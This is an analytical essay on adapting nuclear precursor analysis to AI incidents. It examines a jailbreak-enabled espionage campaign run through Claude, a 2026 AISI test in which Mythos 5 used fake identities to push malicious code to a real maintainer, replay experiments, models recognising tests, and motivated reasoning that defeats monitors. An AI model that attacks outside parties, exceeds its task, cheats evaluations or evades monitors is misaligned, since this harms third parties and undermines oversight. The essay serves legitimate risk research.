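| What happened | Who did it | Nearest tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Convinced Claude that it was helping a security firm test defenses | People | None |
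| Mapped the targets' systems and searched for weak points | Claude, almost alone | Reconnaissance |
| Wrote attack code and used it to get in | Claude, once a person approved | Resource development, initial access, execution |
| Collected login details and used them to reach other systems | Claude, with approval for sensitive systems | Credential access, discovery, lateral movement |
| Created a hidden account for later use | Claude | Persistence |
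| Sorted the stolen data and copied it out | Claude, with a final approval | Collection, exfiltration |
| Noticed the activity and banned the accounts | Anthropic | None |

Most of the sequence was familiar, but that is only weak evidence of good coverage, because the tactics are so broad that almost any theft of data from a network would fit them. The simple reactor models that Wheatley and colleagues proposed have the same weakness, with blocks as broad as "decay heat removal".

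The method fits less well, because SaferAI's espionage model is about malware that keeps rewriting itself to avoid detection, whereas this group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools and wrote software that let Claude operate them. An analyst who required the method to match would have to say the path was absent from the model. The broader reading seems fairer, because Murray and colleagues deliberately kept some steps general for state attackers, whose methods are often unknown.

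The two rows with no matching tactic concern access to the AI system itself. The modelers assumed that attackers could use an AI system's full abilities, since people regularly get around safeguards, and they mention that a later version could include the chance of failing to do so. The campaign partly supports that assumption, as a false story was enough to get Claude to cooperate. But Anthropic eventually detected the attack because it was sustained, and closed the group's accounts over the following ten days. A risk model that leaves out detection and account closure will overstate the risk from AI systems that a company runs on its own servers. It may be about right for AI models that attackers can download, because nobody can cut off access to those.

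The estimates needed more correction than the steps. SaferAI's model gave a lower expected loss from elite state espionage with the AI of 2025 than with no AI, and all four factors in the formula fell. Murray and colleagues suggest two reasons. Claude, acting as the expert, judged that AI tools of the time would mislead such skilled attackers and slow them down. It also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which can lower an average unintentionally. For example, if an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 10 percent chance of costing $21 million, the average is $3 million. An expert who estimates the cost with AI at about $1.5 million, but leaves out the rare $21 million loss, halves the average despite believing that AI makes a typical attack worse.

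The campaign partly supports the first reason. Anthropic reports that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, including login details that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

But the estimate for the number of attempts looks wrong. Anthropic calculates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. If staff time limits a group like this, doing only 10 to 20 percent of the work would let the same people attempt five to ten times as many attacks. Even with five times as many attempts, the chance of success or the damage per success would have to fall by more than 80 percent for the expected loss to go down. Having to check Claude's false claims surely hindered the group, but probably not by that much.

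This calculation shows little more than the direction of the change. Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, so its figures may understate how much of the work people did. A handful of successes in about 30 attempts can't show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate, because nobody knows how the same group would have done without it. Anthropic does not estimate the damage in dollars, and one campaign is weak evidence of how many other groups are doing the same. An analyst could therefore justify raising one of the four factors but would have to leave the other three unchanged.

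This test is fairer because the modelers ran their latest simulations in October 2025, a month before Anthropic published its report, although their paper came out in December and cites the campaign. The estimates describe AI systems of that period. Later systems are far more capable, so the model would need new estimates by now whatever the test showed.

### Three possible outcomes

The two incidents suggest a simple way to record the result of a comparison.

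| Outcome | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Path absent | The model lacks at least one step that the event needed to reach the harm | GPT-4o, compared with OpenAI's launch checks |
| Path present but misjudged | The model has the steps, but the event suggests that an estimate or assumption is well off | The espionage campaign, compared with SaferAI's model |
| Path present as expected | The model has the steps, and the event gives no reason to change the numbers | An amateur who uses AI to write personalized phishing emails and redirects an invoice |

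The last example is hypothetical, but SaferAI's model of amateur attackers includes the same sequence. Of the nine models, that one showed the largest increase in risk from 2025 AI, partly because the simulated experts expected AI to help with personalized emails.

NRC staff made a similar distinction without naming it. For most of the entries on Reyes's list, the plant's study left out an initiating event or a failure mode, but for LaSalle and Davis-Besse the main problem was that the study set a probability too low. This distinction matters more for AI because so many of the estimates are guesses. If analysts counted every wrong estimate as a gap in the model, nearly every incident would seem to reveal a gap.

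The result depends on which version of the risk model the analyst uses. OpenAI's launch checks had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, and the company was adding one by May. An analyst who used the later version would find that it included the sequence of events that led to the incident, and would overrate the checks in place at the time. Analysts should use the version that existed before the incident, so developers have to keep dated copies of old versions.

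"Misjudged" is the hardest of the three to establish. If an event's modeled frequency is once in 100 years, the chance of it happening in the first year is only about 1 percent. But if the model has 50 such paths, the chance that at least one occurs in any given year is about 40 percent. One surprise is therefore a good reason to re-examine that path, but not to reject the whole model.

The choice of incidents can distort the count even more. Anthropic described its case as the first of its kind, and OpenAI explained a failure that its users had already noticed. Companies have less reason to write at length about incidents that went as expected. Analysts who mapped only the published accounts would probably find far too many absent and misjudged paths. The NRC's shares of 15 to 30 percent are meaningful because the staff began with every precursor from a given period.

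### Whether anyone has made the comparison

Nobody seems to have published a study that systematically traces AI incidents through the paths in an AI risk model. Rao and colleagues' comparison of categories comes closest. *RiskLens* (2026) instead matches descriptions of past incidents to a new product to inform its risk assessment. That should help assessors think of more paths, but it doesn't test the paths they already have.

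Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that AI risk modeling had no way to check its predictions against outcomes. The catastrophes the models describe have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. Reports of cyberattacks often leave out whether the attackers used AI, and how it helped them if they did. The experts also thought that many current models might give only a lower bound on risk, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong.

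Workshop participants suggested testing risk models in parts. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give novice hackers an AI system and measure how much better they do. This is a good way to check a single number in a model like SaferAI's. It can't reveal a path missing from the model, because the researchers have to choose the task in advance.

Participants generally agreed that modelers should update a risk model when a new type of attack is documented. That is sensible, but modelers who update only after striking events won't learn how often ordinary incidents fit the model. The NRC's routine is better for that purpose because it applies the same comparison to every event above a threshold.

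In a small first study, two analysts could take every AI-assisted cyberattack that developers described in detail over one year and, working separately, trace each through SaferAI's nine models as they stood beforehand. They could then publish the cases on which they disagreed. If the models lacked the paths of four out of 20 attacks, the true share of attacks of that kind with unmodeled paths could be anywhere from about 6 to 44 percent. The NRC's first estimate, based on only five unmodeled events, was not much more precise.

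## Estimating how serious an AI incident could have been, and acting on it

An NRC analyst maps an event onto a plant's model and uses the model's probabilities to calculate a CCDP. AI risk models rarely contain usable figures for this, so an analyst needs another source. Researchers can rerun an AI incident, whereas nobody can rerun the 1977 event at Davis-Besse with a slower crew. They return the AI model to the point just before the incident and let it carry on, hundreds of times, to see how often it does the same thing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, did this with an incident in its own testing.

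### The July 2026 incident

AISI was measuring how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks to find a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, because they wanted to see the most the models could do.

On 28 July 2026, security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the testers stopped every run within an hour. In 10 of the runs, agents had acted against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project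 and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer recognized the code as malicious, and the maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting harm, but thought several cases had come close to causing it.

Nobody was monitoring the agents live, and in some runs the instructions also wrongly ruled out the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten runs with this error, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But agents also went beyond their task in some runs with correct instructions, so the error only partly explains their behavior.

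The internet access and the missing filters were deliberate choices, more like a diesel generator out for planned maintenance than a broken one. An analyst would hold both conditions fixed, so the score would apply only to models running under them, and the public does not get models set up that way.

### Replaying the incident

Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and restarted the task from there. A simulator made up the responses to the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers also added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They ran 25 trials of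 up to 50 turns at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, for a total of 225 trials per model.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials that had all 16 clarifications, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89 percent. When the researchers asked it directly, it needed about four clarifications to answer, more often than not, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but it went on attacking. They then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 trials.

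The ten models continued in 42 percent of trials on average. That figure counts both preparing and attempting a harmful action, so it overstates how often the models would have carried one out. Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's newer models, never continued.

These rates can capture paths that a CCDP would miss because the modelers left them out. In a replay, the system itself produces the behavior, so it can do something that nobody had listed.

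Anthropic ran its own replays and also measured how often the attack began; Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) gives the main results. Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of trials, but in only 13 percent when researchers had inserted remarks about the risk to real people into its earlier reasoning. Once it had started, the model stopped unprompted in 2 percent of trials, and in 5 percent when it received more information that the developers were real. Newer models started the attack in 0 to 13 percent of trials.

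Both sets of replays suggest that a safeguard is far more effective before an attack begins than afterwards. The early remarks cut the number of attacks by a factor of about six, whereas the later information had almost no effect. However, an operator can't normally write remarks into a model's reasoning, so a practical safeguard might work less well.

### Similar situations

NASA's precursor teams asked where else the mechanism behind an anomaly could act. Järviniemi and colleagues could test this directly by putting eight models through 100 other simulated hacking challenges, each starting after several failed attempts. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task.

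| Model | Developer | Trials | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

So the July incident was not a fluke caused by one faulty test. The two models with zeros in the table gave different reasons for holding back. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacking is easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because it reached its text limit in 153 of its 200 trials.

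None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use, since the researchers designed the challenges to resemble the incident.

### What a replay leaves out

Unlike a diesel generator, an AI model can sometimes recognize a test. In 89 percent of trials in the 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool output was fabricated. Mythos 5's reasoning included the possibility of an alignment test, a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2 percent of trials. This possibility came up much more often in the reasoning of Anthropic's newer models, which also attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether training made these models safer or whether they behaved better because they recognized the test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed.

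The effect could be large. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90 percent of trials and never attacks in those trials, but attacks in 10 percent of the rest. The measured attack rate would be 1 percent. In real use, if nothing made the model suspect a test, the rate would be 10 percent.

The result can also overstate the danger, because a model may attack more freely if it treats the target as fake. It is still useful, since models sometimes treat real targets as fake too. Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as simulated during the original incident, and OpenAI has reported that models reasoned about being in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic.

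Replays also leave out other people. The simulator supplied every response, so the trials don't measure how often a real maintainer would accept the code or a bystander would notice something wrong. The trials also ended after 50 turns, whereas the original agent continued until it used up its text allowance.

A replay of a single agent also can't reproduce interactions between agents, just as a single-reactor model could not fully represent Fukushima Daiichi. This omission is easier to overlook. In the original tests, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

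Finally, the replays started from a slightly different situation than the incident. The original summary described real people as "personas", and the researchers replaced such wording before every trial. They had to do this to test the effect of accurate information, but the original wording probably made an attack more likely.

### A conditional probability for the incident

To calculate a counterpart to CCDP, an analyst has to choose an end state. For the worst run, it could be serious harm to people who install the corrupted software. Under the failure memory approach, the analyst would take the submitted code as given but not treat the maintainer's refusal as certain. The figures below are illustrative except the first, which comes from Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 stopped unprompted in 2 percent of trials.

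| What would have had to happen | Probability | Where an estimate could come from |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps attacking | 0.98 | Replays |
| The maintainer accepts the code | 0.1 | Expert judgment, or trials with maintainers who have agreed to take part |
| Nobody withdraws it before many people install it | 0.3 | Records of past attacks through software updates |
| It causes serious damage | 0.2 | Expert judgment |

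Conditional probability of serious damage = 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 6 × 10⁻³

The result for Mythos 5 depends least on the best-measured number, since changing it from 0.98 to 1 makes almost no difference. But the chance that a maintainer accepts the code could reasonably be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5, which moves the result from about 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻². Expert judgment therefore still determines whether the incident looks like a minor precursor or a major one. The scores for Wolf Creek and Byron also depended mainly on guesses about how people would respond.

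The 83 percent of trials in which Mythos 5 started the attack doesn't appear in this calculation, just as the frequency of an initiating event does not appear in a CCDP. It matters for the counterpart to ΔCDP, which is the extra risk from having a flawed model in service. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million long tasks before it replaces the model, and one task in 100,000 leads to a situation like those in the 100 challenges. With Mythos 5's rate of 60 percent:

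Expected cases of serious damage = 10 × 0.6 × 0.006 ≈ 0.04

With Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3 percent, the result would be 200 times lower. Replays are most useful for comparing two models in the same situation.

Finding out how often such situations arise is much harder. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. The company found the first three by scanning about 141,000 records of test runs that might have had internet access, a rate of one incident per 47,000 records. It later searched 481 million records of many kinds and found only the same three and a fourth that the first scan had missed, a rate of one per 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower, probably because most of the extra records came from runs in which an agent could not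 reach a real system. An analyst would need to count only the runs in which an agent could reach one.

### Short-lived models and shared flaws

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, and by October AISI was testing newer Anthropic models. A score for the July incident therefore describes a model that many users will soon stop using. American utilities raised a similar objection in the 1980s, arguing that repairs had made old precursors irrelevant. But a reactor runs for decades, so a precursor from the year before usually still describes most of the plant.

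However, replacing a model does not reliably remove the flaw. OpenAI's successive models attempted delivery in 0, 7 and 32 percent of trials, so the problem seems to have grown with each release. Analysts can rerun the same scenarios on each new model, which is far quicker than waiting for another incident. They should therefore treat the scenarios as the lasting product of an investigation and record the model version and date with every score. They also need to write new scenarios regularly, because published ones can end up in training data, which would make a good result less informative.

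A flaw in an AI model reaches all its users at once. The nearest nuclear equivalent is a common-cause failure, but even reactors of the same design have different maintenance crews and operating histories. Copies of an AI model are identical, so the NRC's discount for faults shared between neighboring reactors has no equivalent for AI.

Suppose 1,000 companies use an agent for the same job, and each has a 1 percent chance of a serious failure. The expected number of failures is ten. If the failures are independent, there will almost certainly be a handful, and people can learn from the earliest ones. If they all depend on one flaw that the model has a 1 percent chance of containing, there is a 99 percent chance of no failures and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. The expected number is still ten, but there would be no early failures to learn from before the rest occurred.

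The same uniformity makes a replay more informative, because a result from one copy applies to every copy with the same settings. The NRC, by contrast, needs a separate risk model for each plant. A developer can also correct a model for everyone at once on its own servers, but not in copies that people have downloaded.

### Adversaries and end states

An attacker looks for the weakest safeguard, unlike a natural hazard such as frazil ice on an intake screen. An attack can become more frequent as soon as criminals learn that it works, and they could learn this from a detailed public analysis. Precursor analysis offers little guidance on this problem because the program's first screening leaves out security-related reports.

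An AI agent can cause a similar problem without any human attacker. In the 100 challenges, Mythos 5 mostly failed to deliver an attack because of practical obstacles, and AISI describes the agents in the July tests as persistently exploring routes that nobody had intended. If a test has five possible ways out, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being open, an agent that tries one at random gets out 10 percent of the time. An agent that tries all five gets out about 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). A risk model that uses the average strength of safeguards will therefore understate the danger from both attackers and persistent agents. Replays can partly correct this if the simulator offers the same range of options as the real environment.

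AI also has no single end state like core damage. An incident might threaten lives, money, private data or people's control over a system, and no common unit covers them all. Core damage is useful because it is easy to recognize and comes shortly before the worst outcomes, even though it doesn't measure harm to people. Three Mile Island counted as 1 because its core was damaged, however few people it hurt.

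AI analysts could choose intermediate end states with the same qualities, such as an agent gaining lasting control of a system outside its permitted environment, or the theft of model weights. Each would need its own score and threshold, because a combined index would lose more information than it conveyed. Some harms, such as a chatbot's effect on its users' mental health, build up gradually and would need a different method.

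### Feeding the result back

Since the incident, AISI has required testers to justify giving agents internet access. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. It began searching old tests for similar behavior, and had scanned around 40,000 records when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI says it had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

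On 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned actions began, AISI published a finding that gave some warning. Models had cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Cheating on a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger, but in both cases a model departs from the intended way of completing a task. Analysts in a precursor program would have asked what a model with the same tendency could do with an open internet connection.

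It is hard to find a published AI risk assessment that changed because of an incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a natural place to look because it sets out its argument as numbered claims. These include the claims that the expected harm from known misalignment (known tendencies to act against the developer's intentions) is low and that the company's threat modeling is sufficient. An incident could be evidence against either. If developers published a short note after each serious incident, listing the claims it affected and why they changed or kept each one, outsiders could check whether developers revise their assessments in response to evidence.

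The July incident suggests that many AI risk models may need to account for AI models justifying their actions with poor reasons. Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated, such as signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools, which many real developers do. It gave more such reasons as the attack went on, although in most trials the new evidence suggested that the maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can also mislead automated monitors that read a model's reasoning. Anthropic had found that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier Mythos 5 incident because of such reasoning.

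The bad behavior and the monitor's failure can thus have a shared cause. Suppose a monitor catches 90 percent of attacks when the model's reasoning is candid but only 20 percent when the reasoning makes the attack sound legitimate. If 80 percent of attacks come with such reasoning, the monitor will catch about a third of them:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

A risk model that used the 90 percent figure would put the chance of a missed attack at 10 percent instead of 66 percent. Other safeguards may not have the same weakness. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic says the protections on its commercial systems would have flagged the behavior in July.

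### Who investigates, and who has reason not to

AISI was investigating a failure of its tests and Anthropic a failure of its model, so each had a reason to emphasize the other's part in the incident. They still shared their findings, and they published separately, so readers can see that they disagreed about the newer models. AISI has also agreed to share the transcripts with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for a third review.

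METR is the closest thing to an outside accident investigator that AI now has, but companies decide how much it can see. For its four other incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents, and allowed employees to share confidential information. The first agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it.

A different METR project had much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* from Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, readers can't know how many unfavorable reviews such a veto would discourage, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

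A permanent body with legal powers could investigate without being invited. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016, modeled on the US board that investigates plane crashes. GovAI's 2026 proposal also includes independent investigations of serious cases. For AI, the most valuable power would probably be to order a developer to preserve the exact model, its settings and its logs, because without them nobody can replay the incident. Replay is the main advantage that AI has over reactors, and a body that only interviewed staff and read documents would lose it.

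Near misses may need a separate reporting system. In American aviation, NASA rather than the regulator collects confidential reports from pilots and others, who receive some protection from penalties for unintentional violations. A similar system for AI could accept reports from individual employees as well as companies. It would have to remove identifying details but keep the sequence of events, which could be difficult because only a few companies build the most advanced models.

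The incentives against disclosure are strong. The Record reports that the recent incidents have raised questions about liability, so a candid account could help someone sue. Details of an attack may also help criminals. Järviniemi and colleagues dealt with this by giving the full transcripts to a small group and redacted ones to a larger group. A permanent body could do the same.

Companies also have a reason not to search for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it was assembling records for METR. It then reviewed hundreds of millions more. A competitor that never searched would have had nothing to disclose and might have appeared safer. Legal protection for companies that report early would not fix this, because a company can't report what it has not found. Regulators could require every large developer to run a standard search and publish how many runs it examined,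 how many of those could have reached outside systems, and how many incidents it found. Zero incidents in a few thousand runs would then look less reassuring than four in hundreds of millions.
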